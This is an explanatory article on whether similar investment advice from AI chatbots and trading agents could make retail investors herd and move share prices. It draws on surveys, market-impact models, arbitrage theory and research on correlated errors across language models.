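# Correlated AI Investment Advice and Market Herding

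## What herding is and how shared advice could cause it

Correlated AI investment advice is similar advice about what to buy or sell that many people get from AI models. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that answer questions in ordinary language. Suppose a million people ask a few of these chatbots this week which shares to buy. If the answers vary widely, the purchases will be spread across the market with no noticeable effect. But if most people get the same five names and buy on Monday morning, those share prices may jump even though nothing about the companies has changed. The question here is whether the second outcome happens or is likely to.

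Most of the people concerned are retail investors: private persons who trade for their own account, as opposed to funds or banks.

### The basic terms

Herding means that many investors trade in the same direction at about the same time because they copy each other or follow a common source.

If retail investors buy 7,000 shares of a small company in one day and sell 3,000, their order imbalance (purchases minus sales) is 4,000 shares. Dividing by the 10,000 shares they traded gives 0.4, on a scale from −1 (all sales) to +1 (all purchases). Someone else has to sell them the extra 4,000 shares, and will want a slightly higher price to do so. If the buying raises the price from $20 to $20.30, its price impact is 30 cents.

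Volatility is the size of price swings, usually measured as the standard deviation of returns. A share that typically moves 4% in a day is more volatile than one that typically moves 1%, even if both end the year where they began. A crowded trade is a position that so many investors hold for the same reason that they cannot all exit without moving the price sharply. If people who took the same tip own a third of the shares in the $20 company, the first to sell may get $20 a share and the last may get $14.

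Price discovery is the process by which trading moves a price towards the value that available information supports. Suppose the company wins a contract that makes each share worth $23. Investors who read the announcement buy at $20, then at $21 and $22, and stop buying near $23.

### Three causes that look alike in the data

An order imbalance of 0.4 looks the same in a trading record whether investors copied each other, followed one adviser or read the same news, but the three causes have very different consequences.

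Copying can start from sensible behaviour. The first two investors like the $20 company and buy shares. The third has read the accounts and has mild doubts, but sees the two purchases, decides that two good opinions outweigh one bad one, and buys too. Everyone who comes later is in the third investor's position. Economists call this an informational cascade, in which people ignore their own information and copy those who acted before them. A thousand purchases may then reflect only two investors' opinions, so one piece of bad news can make the cascade collapse.

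Investors who share an adviser can make similar trades without seeing what the others do. Each asks in private, gets an answer that seems personal, and places an order. Hiding investors' trades from one another would stop a cascade, but it would not stop a million people who use the same chatbot from placing similar orders.

In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) had OpenAI's GPT models choose between a risky stock and a safe bond after showing them a picture unrelated to the investment. Cheerful pictures made the models more likely to pick the stock, but did not change their stated probability that the stock was a good one. Such a bias would matter more in an adviser that millions consult than in a single investor, because it could push many people in the same direction. However, users bring different pictures and chats, so the biases should partly cancel out unless something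 puts the same context in front of all of them. In Zheng's estimates, the effect also nearly vanished in the newest models tested, the GPT-5.4 family.

Investors may also trade alike because they are reacting to the same true news. Suppose a fire destroys the $20 company's main factory, and the shares are now worth $12. Every holder who hears of it wants to sell. The order imbalance becomes steeply negative, the price drops 40% and volatility rises sharply. This is price discovery, although it looks like a panic on a chart. If investors had not reacted alike, some buyer would have paid $19 for a share worth $12. Similar trading on correct information is harmless to the market as a whole and usually useful to it.

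Later price movements help to tell the cases apart. After true news, the price tends to stay at its new level, while a rise caused only by a popular tip should fade once the buyers run out. The test is imperfect because a reversal can take months, and other news can move the price in the meantime.

A chatbot can also be the channel through which true news travels. If ten thousand shareholders ask about the fire and the answer is a correct reading of the announcement, they will sell together and the price will reach $12 sooner. Zheng puts both effects into one small model, in which α is the share of investors who use AI:

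pricing error(α) = information-processing error + context-correlated error

The information-processing error falls as α rises, because AI helps people understand company news. The context-correlated error rises, because more people share the same irrelevant leans. AI therefore makes prices more accurate up to some level of adoption and less accurate beyond it. Zheng shows this turning point but gives no number for it, so the model is a reason to expect a threshold, but we can't use it to tell which side of the threshold the market is on.

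Another of Zheng's tests suggests that a shared adviser would matter most when news is vague. Zheng trained four versions of a GPT model on cheerful or gloomy texts, some of them financial news and some restaurant reviews, and then had each version score about 177,000 news items as good or bad for the company. The versions disagreed most about items with no clear direction. For example, when the manufacturer Nordson updated its annual guidance, the version trained on cheerful financial news scored the item as good news and the gloomy one scored it as bad. Competent advisers will mostly agree on clear news, and that agreement is useful, but the answer depends more on the adviser when the news is vague.

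### The four links

Shared advice does harm only if the advice is similar, people follow it, they act at about the same time, and their orders move prices away from value.

If each of the million people in the earlier example has $500 to invest, their possible demand is $500 million. If half of them are told to buy and half to sell, most of the orders cancel out, though how far they cancel depends on how correlated the answers are. If everybody is told to buy but only one in twenty does, demand falls to $25 million. If they all buy, but spread their orders evenly over the roughly 250 trading days of a year, the market has to absorb $2 million a day instead of $500 million in one morning.

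The effect on prices depends on what people buy and how other investors respond. Putting $500 million into a fund that holds thousands of companies would barely move their share prices, but the same amount is enough to buy half of a company worth $1 billion. Professional investors may also trade in the opposite direction. A fund that believes a share is worth $20 has good reason to sell at $22, and its selling pushes the price back down. If the advice was right, the buying moves the price towards the share's real value and does little or no harm.

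All four links must hold, so one weak link is enough to keep the damage small. Evidence about one link also reveals very little about the next, so each finding has to be judged by the link it tests. For example, finding that two chatbots recommend the same ten shares is some evidence that their advice is similar, but it doesn't show whether anyone buys the shares.

### How many people ask, and how many act

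Adoption figures are relevant to the second link, uptake, but they are easy to misread because "using AI for investing" can mean having a chatbot explain what a bond is, asking it what to buy, acting on its answer, or letting it place the order. Only the last two result in orders that reach the market.

The largest figure comes from OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), which says that more than 200 million people a month bring money questions to ChatGPT. That total includes people asking about budgeting and planning for future goals, so it doesn't show how many want share tips. The product announced there can read a user's linked bank and investment accounts but cannot change anything in them, so the user still has to trade elsewhere.

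Surveys get closer to investors, though most of the sponsors sell investments or serve people who do:

- SoFi's *AI investing survey 2026* (2026) comes from a US online bank and broker, which surveyed 1,000 US adults.
- HSBC's *The Trust Threshold* (2026) reports a poll that the bank commissioned from Ipsos, covering 9,993 people in ten markets with at least $100,000 to invest. For the American respondents alone, HSBC (2026) published separate figures.
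- Investing.com, a market-data site, surveyed 938 US investors, and Hedge Fund Alpha carried the results in April.
- Opinium's *AI and Investing* covers 836 UK investors, whom the pollster questioned in June 2026 in partnership with The Investment Association, the trade body of British fund managers.
- The fund manager Fidelity International surveyed 13,000 retail investors in Europe and Asia Pacific. The UK results appear in International Adviser's *One in four UK retail investors uses AI to inform financial decisions*.
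- eToro's *Retail investors flock to AI tools* (2025) is the trading platform's own survey of 11,000 retail investors in 13 countries.
- YouGov, a polling company, used its own questionnaire in June 2026 and drew 854 do-it-yourself investors from a nationally representative US sample.

| Survey | Use AI for information | Get ideas from it | Let it shape decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoFi, US | 75% | – | 86% of users have made a decision based on it |
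| HSBC, ten markets | 73% | 32% (last idea) | 12% (main influence on last decision) |
| HSBC, US only | 57% | 19% (last idea) | 7% (main influence on last decision) |
| Investing.com, in Hedge Fund Alpha, US | 62% | 34% | 22% (help with portfolio decisions) |
| Opinium, UK | 54% | 11% | – |
| Fidelity, in International Adviser, UK | – | – | 23% (support for decisions) |
| eToro, 13 countries | – | – | 19% (pick or alter investments) |
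| YouGov, US | 14% | – | – |

Any headline about how many investors "use AI" deserves caution, since estimates for the same country in the same year were 14% and 75%. Part of the gap must come from the wording of the questions and who answered them. YouGov looked only at people who invest without an adviser and counted those who use AI to learn about investment products or strategies, while SoFi counted anyone who asks AI investing questions.

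The drop within a single survey is more informative, because the same people answered every question. In HSBC's survey of ten markets, 73% of respondents use AI for finance and investment, 32% got their last investment idea from it, and 12% call it the main influence on their last decision. HSBC sells human advice, so it has an interest in that last figure being low, and the figure leaves out decisions that AI may have tipped without being the main influence. Still, herding moves prices through orders that arrive together, and HSBC's measure is closer to that than SoFi's 86%, which counts anyone who has ever made a decision based on an AI answer.

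Blankespoor, Croom and Grant (2024), in *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information*, surveyed 2,175 retail investors, about half of them customers of the broker Public. Some 47% had used generative AI for investing, and 41% of those users did so only rarely. Public also shared 40,000 questions that customers had asked its chatbot. Customers mostly asked it to explain or interpret something, such as how healthy a company's margins were. In many other questions, they asked it to pick out shares that met certain criteria, which is close to asking for a recommendation.

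Use is growing and is much higher among the young. In eToro's survey, it rose from 13% to 19% in a year. In Fidelity's, 36% of British investors aged 18 to 34 used AI for investment decisions, compared with 5% of those over 55. Older people tend to own more, so counting users could overstate the money involved. HSBC's figures are evidence against this, since use rose to 82% among its wealthiest respondents.

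Letting AI trade is the newest step, and so far a small one. In May 2026 the US broker Robinhood began to let customers connect their own AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, to special accounts. It also announced spending controls, an instant off switch and order previews (Robinhood, 2026). By early July customers had opened more than 70,000 such accounts, mostly to experiment, according to The Information. Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that in late September the company offered ready-made agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers, and that the number of agent accounts had passed 150,000. The agents were making nearly 30 million transactions a day. That is around 200 per account, so the figure probably includes requests for data as well as orders.

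Agent accounts held over $250 million of the nearly $400 billion on Robinhood's platform, according to a transcript of the October earnings call, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That is only about 0.06% of the total, or roughly $1,700 per agent account.

The design matters more than the present size because it affects three of the links at once. Customers choose among a few models from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and one of the cheaper models is free until the end of the year, which may steer many of them to the same one. The agent can place orders itself, so customers don't have to act on its advice. Customers can also tell an agent to check the market every morning and trade when certain conditions hold, which could bunch orders in time. Roberts suggests that agents might confer and then move into or out of an asset together. Agents that ran on the same model, at the same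 hour, with similar instructions could do this without conferring.

It is hard to tell how concentrated the advice is. OpenAI's figure of 200 million covers only its own users and doesn't show what share of the total they make up, though a single provider with that many people asking about money is a large common source. How much of the trading retail investors do matters just as much, and it varies by stock. If they did a fifth of the trading in a large company's stock, and AI were the main influence on 12% of their decisions, as in HSBC's survey, AI would steer about 2.4% of the trading, counting both purchases and sales. With the same 12% in a small company where they did four-fifths of the trading, AI would steer nearly 10%.

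## Theory: why similar errors do not cancel

If a million people misjudge a share independently, about as many will overvalue it as undervalue it, and their mistakes will nearly cancel. Even a very small amount of shared advice weakens this cancellation. The theory connects the first of the four links, similar advice, to the last, price moves. It can't show whether people follow the advice or act at the same time, so those two links are assumptions in the calculations.

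### The part of the error that never shrinks

Suppose N investors each estimate what a share is worth. Every estimate has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the sum of the errors consists of N variances of σ² and N(N−1) covariances of ρσ², one for each ordered pair of investors. Taking the average means dividing the sum by N, which divides its variance by N²:

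variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N−1)ρσ²] / N² = (1−ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

As more investors join, the term (1−ρ)σ²/N shrinks towards zero, but ρσ² stays the same because it doesn't contain N. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) call ρσ² a floor in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*.

The floor exists because each error has a common part as well as a personal part. The common part might be an outdated earnings figure that a chatbot gives to everyone, and the personal part might be one user's fondness for the brand. Averaging cancels the personal parts because they point in different directions, but the outdated figure remains because it is in every estimate.

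If each investor's estimate is typically wrong by $2 and the errors are independent, the average of a hundred estimates is typically wrong by 20 cents, and the average of a million by a fifth of a cent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, the average of a hundred estimates is typically wrong by 66 cents, and increasing the number to a million only reduces this to 63 cents.

The formula is about errors, so it should exclude investors who trade alike because they are right. Ross and colleagues therefore remove the part of each trader's order that responds to the gap between price and value, and apply the formula to the rest.

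### How many advisers a group is worth

The same formula shows how many fully independent advisers would be as reliable as a correlated group. Setting σ² divided by the effective number equal to the variance above gives, for n advisers:

effective number = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

As the number of advisers, n, grows, the equivalent number of independent advisers approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand advisers are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller set of independent ones.

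*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine AI models that answered the same questions about language. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine counted as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent models. Adding more models like them would not raise the total above 2.6. The formula treats all pairs of models as equally correlated, which they weren't, but a second method without that assumption gave nearly the same answer.

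Ignoring the correlation makes a group look far more certain than it is. For ten models with a correlation of 0.206, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts the true variance of the average vote at about 2.85 times what it would be if the votes were independent. The correlation can be higher for stock tips. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, found a correlation of 0.96 among three AI models' errors, which makes the three equivalent to 1.03 independent advisers. A user who gets a recommendation to buy from all three has learned barely more than from asking one.

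### A million orders of $500

Suppose a million users each place a $500 order in the same share on the same day, and each is as likely to buy as to sell. If they decide independently, the standard deviation of net flow (purchases minus sales) is $500 × √1,000,000 = $0.5 million. The orders total $500 million, so nearly all of them cancel.

If any two orders instead have a correlation of 0.01, the variance of the net flow is multiplied by 1 + 999,999 × 0.01, or about 10,000, and the standard deviation by about 100. The typical net flow is then $50 million. By the effective-number formula, the million users are equivalent to 100 independent traders with $5 million each.

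With a correlation of 0.01, two users picked at random would choose the same side 50.5% of the time instead of 50%, a difference nobody would notice by talking to them. But this correlation can arise when the crowd splits 55 to 45 each day, with the favoured side changing from day to day. On a day when more users buy, there are 550,000 purchases and 450,000 sales, which leaves net purchases of $50 million.

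Professional managers' trades are more alike than this. In *Co-impact*, Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues (2018) studied 7.7 million large orders that US institutions placed between 2007 and 2010. They estimated the correlation between different managers' choices to buy or sell at about 0.025.

The correlation between chatbot users' orders depends heavily on uptake. If each user follows the chatbot with probability q and otherwise trades at random, the correlation between two users' orders is q² times the correlation between the answers they get, because both users have to follow the chatbot. If q is 0.12, in line with HSBC's figure for AI as the main influence on a decision, even identical answers would give a correlation of only 0.0144. To reach 0.01, the answers would need a correlation of about 0.7. An assumption of 0.01 is therefore demanding at present levels of uptake, but not absurd.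 The assumption that a million people trade the same share on the same day is much less realistic.

To turn the flow into a price move, traders and researchers use the square-root impact rule:

price move ≈ daily volatility × √(net flow / daily trading volume)

Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, tested the rule on every liquid stock on the Tokyo exchange over eight years. They estimated the power of the flow at 0.489 on average, where an exact square root would be 0.5. They also estimated the multiplier in front of the formula, which the version above rounds to 1, at 0.84 on average. For Apple, *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) reports a multiplier of 0.69, or 0.34 after a correction for bias, so the rule as written may overstate the effect on the largest US stocks.

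Researchers worked out the rule from large orders by single investors. It may also apply to a crowd, because Bucci and colleagues found that prices respond to the total net flow, however many investors it comes from. If that holds for retail orders too, a million small orders that add up to $50 million of net buying should move the price about as much as one fund buying $50 million of shares.

With daily volatility of 2%, the rule gives these price moves:

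| Users' orders | Typical net flow | Share trading $1 billion a day | Share trading $30 billion a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | $0.5 million | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| Correlation of 0.01 | $50 million | 0.45% | 0.08% |
| All on one side | $500 million | 1.4% | 0.26% |

The $50 million flow moves the price of a $100 share by 45 cents if the stock trades $1 billion a day, which is less than a quarter of an ordinary day's movement. If the stock trades $30 billion a day, the flow moves the price by 8 cents. Very liquid stocks absorb the flow because it is a tiny fraction of their daily trading, 0.17% for the second stock compared with 5% for the first. Price impact also grows with the square root of the flow, so a flow a hundred times larger moves the price only ten times as far.

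The estimates in the corners of the table are the least reliable. Bucci and colleagues found that the rule fits flows of roughly 0.1% to 10% of daily volume. Below that range, the price response is closer to proportional to the flow, so the figures for independent orders are probably too high. The $500 million flow in the share that trades $1 billion a day is far above the range, so the 1.4% estimate is little more than a guess.

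A shared tip could matter for the share price of a small company. If a share has $50 million of daily trading and a daily volatility of 4%, a hundred thousand users who split 55 to 45 would produce a net flow of $5 million, a tenth of the day's trading, and move the price by about 1.3%. This is almost three times the effect in the main example, with a tenth of the users.

### Why orders without information move prices

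It may seem odd that purchases with no knowledge behind them should raise a price at all. Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, gave the classic explanation. An insider knows what a share is worth. Noise traders buy and sell at random. Market makers, the dealers who take the other side of every order, see only the total and can't tell whose orders are whose. A surge of buying might mean that the insider has good news, so they raise the price to protect themselves. In the notation of Kyle (2023), in *Market Microstructure Invariance*:

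price change = λ × net orders, where λ = ½ × σF/σU

Here σF is the uncertainty about the share's value and σU is the typical size of the noise traders' net order. If σF is $2 and σU is 10,000 shares, λ is a hundredth of a cent per share, so net purchases of 10,000 shares raise the price by $1.

In Kyle's model, bad shared advice hurts the people who take it but does not make prices more volatile, contrary to the usual worry about herding. Suppose chatbots double the noise traders' typical net order to 20,000 shares. Market makers expect more noise, so λ halves. The insider doubles its trades, because the extra noise hides them. The price is exactly as volatile as before, but the noise traders' expected loss to the insider (½ × σF × σU) rises from $10,000 to $20,000.

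However, Kyle points out that the result disappears if the insider dislikes risk. It also requires market makers to know how large the noise is. If they have set λ for independent retail orders and the users start to act together, each wave of orders will move the price at the old rate until the market makers notice the change.

In Kyle's model, price impact also grows in proportion to order size, while measured impact grows roughly with the square root of order size. *The "double" square-root law*, a 2025 analysis of Tokyo trading records, attributes the square-root pattern to the mechanics of how a market processes each order, without anyone having to infer hidden information. If this is right, a purchase made on a chatbot's bad tip should move the price much like any other.

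### Cascades need people to watch one another

Orders can also become correlated without a common adviser. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch published the best-known model of informational cascades in 1992. In their model, people choose one after another between two options. Each person gets a private hint about which is better and sees the earlier choices but not the earlier hints. Once one option is ahead by two choices, the next person's own hint is too weak to outweigh that lead, so they and everyone after them choose the leading option.

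If each hint is right 60% of the time and people toss a coin when the evidence is balanced, the crowd settles on the wrong option about 37% of the time, compared with 40% for someone who relied on a single hint. A majority vote of a thousand people who each followed their own hint would almost never be wrong, because it would use all their hints, while the cascade leaves nearly all of that information unused.

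The options in the 1992 model have a fixed price, but in a share market each purchase raises the price and makes the next one less attractive, which works against a cascade. Correlation from shared advice does not depend on a sequence of earlier trades, so chatbot users can be correlated from their first order. Public news easily reverses a cascade, but it may not correct these users unless it changes the chatbot's answers or they read it themselves.

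The two can combine when a chatbot searches the web for popular shares. It passes on other people's choices, so its users are partly copying investors they never see.

### Trend-following and contrarian advice

So far the advice has had only a direction, buy or sell. How it responds to past prices also matters, because advice to buy what has risen feeds on itself, while advice to buy what has fallen does the opposite. A simple model of daily returns captures this:

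r_t = ε_t + a·r_{t−1}

Today's return, r_t, is the effect of today's news, ε_t, plus a fraction, a, of yesterday's return. Trend-following advice makes this fraction positive, and contrarian advice makes it negative.

Suppose news lifts a share by 1%. If a is 0.3, trend-followers add 0.3% the next day, 0.09% the day after, and so on, and the total rise approaches 1%/(1−0.3), or 1.43%. If a is −0.3, contrarians sell after the rise, and the price settles 0.77% above its starting price. The total effect of any piece of news is its initial effect times 1/(1−a), so the variance per day over a long horizon is σ²/(1−a)², where σ² is the variance of the initial effect. That is about 2.04σ² with the trend-followers and 0.59σ² with the contrarians. If news moves the share by 1% on a typical day, the standard deviation of a year's return is about 16% without either group, 23% with the trend-followers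 and 12% with the contrarians.

The variance of a single day's return is σ²/(1−a²), which is 1.10σ² in both cases because squaring removes the sign of a. A study that measures only daily volatility could therefore miss that sign, which is the most important thing about the advice.

Stable prices can still be inaccurate. If the news really made the company 1% more valuable, trend-following advice leaves its shares 0.43% too expensive, and contrarian advice leaves them 0.23% too cheap. Contrarian advice helps most when the original price move was a mistake.

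Ross and colleagues note that the floor ρσ² understates the long-run variance when errors carry over from one period to the next.

The value of 0.3 is only for illustration. It would be hard to sustain in a large stock, because anyone who noticed that a 1% rise today meant another 0.3% tomorrow could buy today and sell tomorrow. Such trading can remove most of the predictability in prices. For example, *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* found that Apple's share price moved almost like a random walk over 178 trading days, even though purchases tended to follow purchases and sales tended to follow sales.

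### When the shared advice is right

The optimistic view is that LLMs help the many investors who are slow to understand news. In the model in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (Lopez-Lira and Tang, 2023), attentive investors grasp most of what a news item means at once, while inattentive ones grasp only a fraction and catch up later. Prices therefore move too little at first and drift afterwards. As more investors use LLMs, more of them understand the news on the first day, and the drift shrinks. In the simulated markets of Ross and colleagues, AI traders also improve prices, unless they all receive the same false commentary.

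Lopez-Lira and Tang looked for this in the profits of a strategy that bought shares with headlines GPT-4 rated as good and sold those with headlines it rated as bad. The strategy's Sharpe ratio (average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation) fell from 6.54 in late 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in early 2024. This decline is consistent with LLM users removing the mispricing, but the largest drop came almost entirely before the public could use ChatGPT, which was released at the end of November 2022. Lopez-Lira and Tang call the evidence suggestive, but it may be weaker than that.

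### Arbitrage and where it fails

When the advice is wrong, arbitrageurs can bet against it. If the crowd pushes the price of a share worth $20 up to $22, for example, a fund can sell it. A fund that doesn't own the shares can borrow some, sell them and buy them back when the price falls. Milton Friedman and Eugene Fama argued in the 1950s and 1960s that such trading keeps prices near value, and that the people on the losing side eventually run out of money.

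De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1989) gave the standard answer in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*. The fund that sells short at $22 can be right that the share is overpriced and still lose money, because the crowd may push the price to $26 before it falls. If the fund has to close its position at $26, it loses $4 a share. This danger, which they call noise-trader risk, leads the fund to make a smaller bet.

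Their model strips away everything else. Two assets pay the same certain dividend, so they should have the same price, but one is in fixed supply and attracts noise traders. These traders get false signals from sources such as stock brokers and technical analysts, and all of them misjudge the asset in the same way at any one time. In the language of the variance formula, their errors have a correlation of 1. If noise traders are a share m of all investors, their misjudgement has variance s² and the interest rate is r, then:

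variance of the price = m²s² / (1+r)²

Noise traders make the asset's price risky even though its dividends carry no risk. Doubling the share of noise traders quadruples the variance of the price. They will not necessarily go broke. If they are moderately optimistic, they hold more of the risky asset than the arbitrageurs do and can earn higher average returns, partly as a reward for bearing risk that they created themselves.

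Closed-end funds offer a test of whether private investors' errors cancel. They hold a known portfolio and have a fixed number of shares, so anyone can compare a fund's price with the value of what it owns. Lee, Shleifer and Thaler (1991), in *Investor Sentiment and the Closed-End Fund Puzzle*, found that different funds' discounts to that value move together and narrow when small companies' shares do well. The funds and small companies have little in common except that private investors tend to own both, which suggests that a mood shared by those investors affects both prices. *Volatility Sentiment and Noise Traders* reports that closed-end funds are more volatile when private investors are unusually optimistic or pessimistic, but only while the market is open. Both findings are correlations, but they are hard to explain if private investors' errors cancel.

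Noise-trader risk comes from not knowing what other investors will believe next, but a chatbot's answers are unusually easy to find out. A fund can ask a chatbot the same question ten thousand times on Sunday night and have a good idea of what users will hear on Monday. It could then sell to those users as they buy, which would keep the price from rising far. This makes betting against chatbot users less risky than betting against most crowds, at least until the next model update changes the answers.

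How well arbitrage corrects a crowd's mistake depends most on how long arbitrageurs can wait. De Long and colleagues show that arbitrage works well if arbitrageurs can wait longer than the mistake lasts, and poorly if they can't. A hedge fund can profit by trading against a bad tip that fades in a week, but if a mistaken belief lasts three years, the fund's investors may lose patience before it fades.

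An error is also harder to correct when it affects many shares at once. A fund can bet against the mispricing of a hundred unrelated small companies and expect most of the bets to work, so these errors should not last long. But if chatbots make millions of people too keen on technology companies, or on shares in general, the fund's bets could all lose money together.

Trading costs also limit arbitrage. Lopez-Lira and Tang found that prices adjusted most slowly in small stocks and after bad news, where trading or short-selling is expensive, and that only traders with very low costs could have profited from the delay. Small stocks are also where a modest crowd moves prices most. All of this assumes that arbitrageurs think differently from the crowd. If professional funds rely on the same models as the public, some of them will buy at $22 when they should be selling.

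## How often different AI models make the same mistakes

Most research on the similarity of AI models' answers comes from outside finance. It uses exam questions, job applications and requests for slogans, so it bears mainly on the first link, whether models give similar advice. The wider problem is called monoculture, which means that many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models that behave alike.

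### How a better adviser can make everyone worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that a more accurate adviser can fail to improve decisions when more than one person uses it. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same applicants. Each firm can use its own recruiter's ranking or an algorithm's, which is more accurate but identical for both firms. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available.

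Suppose there are two good applicants and one bad one, and the rankings place the bad one as follows:

| Ranking | Bad applicant first | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each recruiter | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Algorithm | 5% | 50% | 45% |

If both firms use their own recruiters, one of them hires the bad applicant 52% of the time, so each firm's risk is 26%. If both use the algorithm, they hire the first two people on its list, who include the bad applicant 55% of the time. Each firm's risk is then 27.5%, even though the algorithm is better than either recruiter. The risk is higher because the second firm takes the next person on the same list instead of having its own recruiter reassess the remaining applicants.

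If one firm goes back to its recruiter while its rival keeps the algorithm, the risk for the firm that switches rises to 29%. Each firm is therefore right to use the algorithm, even though both would be better off if neither did.

In the examples that Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated, the loss was small, at about 4% of the value of the people hired in one and about 0.2% in another with three firms. The loss also depends on the kind of error, and under one standard model of ranking, sharing an adviser makes no difference. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) found an upper limit on the loss for any number of firms and advisers. Firms that each choose the advice that suits them best still get at least half the value they could have got together, provided that no hire has negative value and every adviser is more likely to put two candidates in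 the right order than the wrong one. The loss can be arbitrarily large if there is no limit on how biased advisers can be.

These percentages don't carry over to markets, because two firms can't hire the same person but many investors can buy the same stock. The incentive does carry over, since an investor who gets better advice from a chatbot than from a relative has good reason to use the chatbot, whatever other investors use.

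### The same people rejected everywhere

Monoculture can also harm the people being judged. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) uses the term outcome homogenisation for cases in which the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker. The paper measures this by dividing the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. For example, if three employers each wrongly reject 20% of applicants and their mistakes are independent, all three would wrongly reject the same 0.8%. If all three actually wrongly reject the same 4%, the measure is 5.

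Researchers tested whether sharing training data leads models to make the same mistakes, using small prediction models trained on German credit records and US census data. Models trained on the same records were generally wrong about the same people more often than models trained on separate samples from the same dataset. The two groups had nearly identical error rates, so checking each model's accuracy would not have revealed the difference.

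*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated hiring with real CVs and 20 LLMs. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms used different LLMs, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random. Some of the 20% may have been rightly rejected as unsuitable. The equivalent in investing would be a sound company that no popular chatbot recommends.

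Among the firms that used LLMs, those that all used the same randomly chosen one made the worst hires. Firms using each AI company's latest model made the best hires. Those models were more alike than a random selection, but their accuracy outweighed the lost diversity.

### Agreement on wrong answers

Two good models will often agree because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and counted how often the pair chose the same wrong answer. They compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. Random choices among the wrong options would match a third of the time, but the models matched 60% of the time. In another comparison, of 349 models on 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

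Models from the same company agreed more, and so did models of similar size. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. According to the regression for the 71 models, two models of average accuracy from different companies would share about 60% of their wrong answers. If both were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they would share about 74%.

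Random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. The best models also miss mostly hard questions, which may have the most tempting wrong answers. Part of the agreement could therefore come from the questions rather than from similarities between the models, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate the two.

Tests on newer models show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* compared six leading models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini, on choosing the better of two answers. The errors of models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between versions of Gemini, so using models from different companies did not make the errors more independent. The six models were equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones. A leading model and a weaker open-weight model (one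 that anyone can download) had a correlation of only 0.07, but the weaker model made more mistakes of its own. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models that sorted software packages were equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones.

A cautious user might check one chatbot's tip with another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often both will accept the same false claim:

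both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 10% of false claims and the correlation is 0.36, both will accept 4.2% of them. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 only reduces this to 3.3%, but halving each model's error rate to 5% reduces it to 2.0%, even with the correlation still at 0.36.

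Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in 15 open-weight models, whose verdicts they inferred from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When the researchers inferred the verdicts another way, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Choosing a more accurate model for a second opinion helps more than choosing one from a different family.

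The worst case for a market is that every popular model is wrong at once, and correlations between pairs of models don't measure how often that happens. In Kohli's test of nine models, all nine were wrong on the same 5% or so of the questions. If their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on less than one question in the whole test. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that every model tried was wrong on 5.2% of the same problems in a mathematics test. But on a test of graduate-level science, at least one of 52 models answered each of the 130 questions correctly, so the risk of a universal mistake evidently depends a great deal on the subject.

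### Questions with many good answers

"What should I invest in?" is an open-ended question with many reasonable answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied how more than 70 models respond to open-ended queries. They gave each model 100 real queries, 50 times each, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river. Two models from the same company wrote the same motto for a page about success and wealth.

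*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that the similarity scores are weaker evidence than they seem. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with scores for answers to unrelated questions, which are bound to be low. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same question, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains. Neither study asked people the same questions, so it is unclear how much more alike the models' answers are than people's would be.

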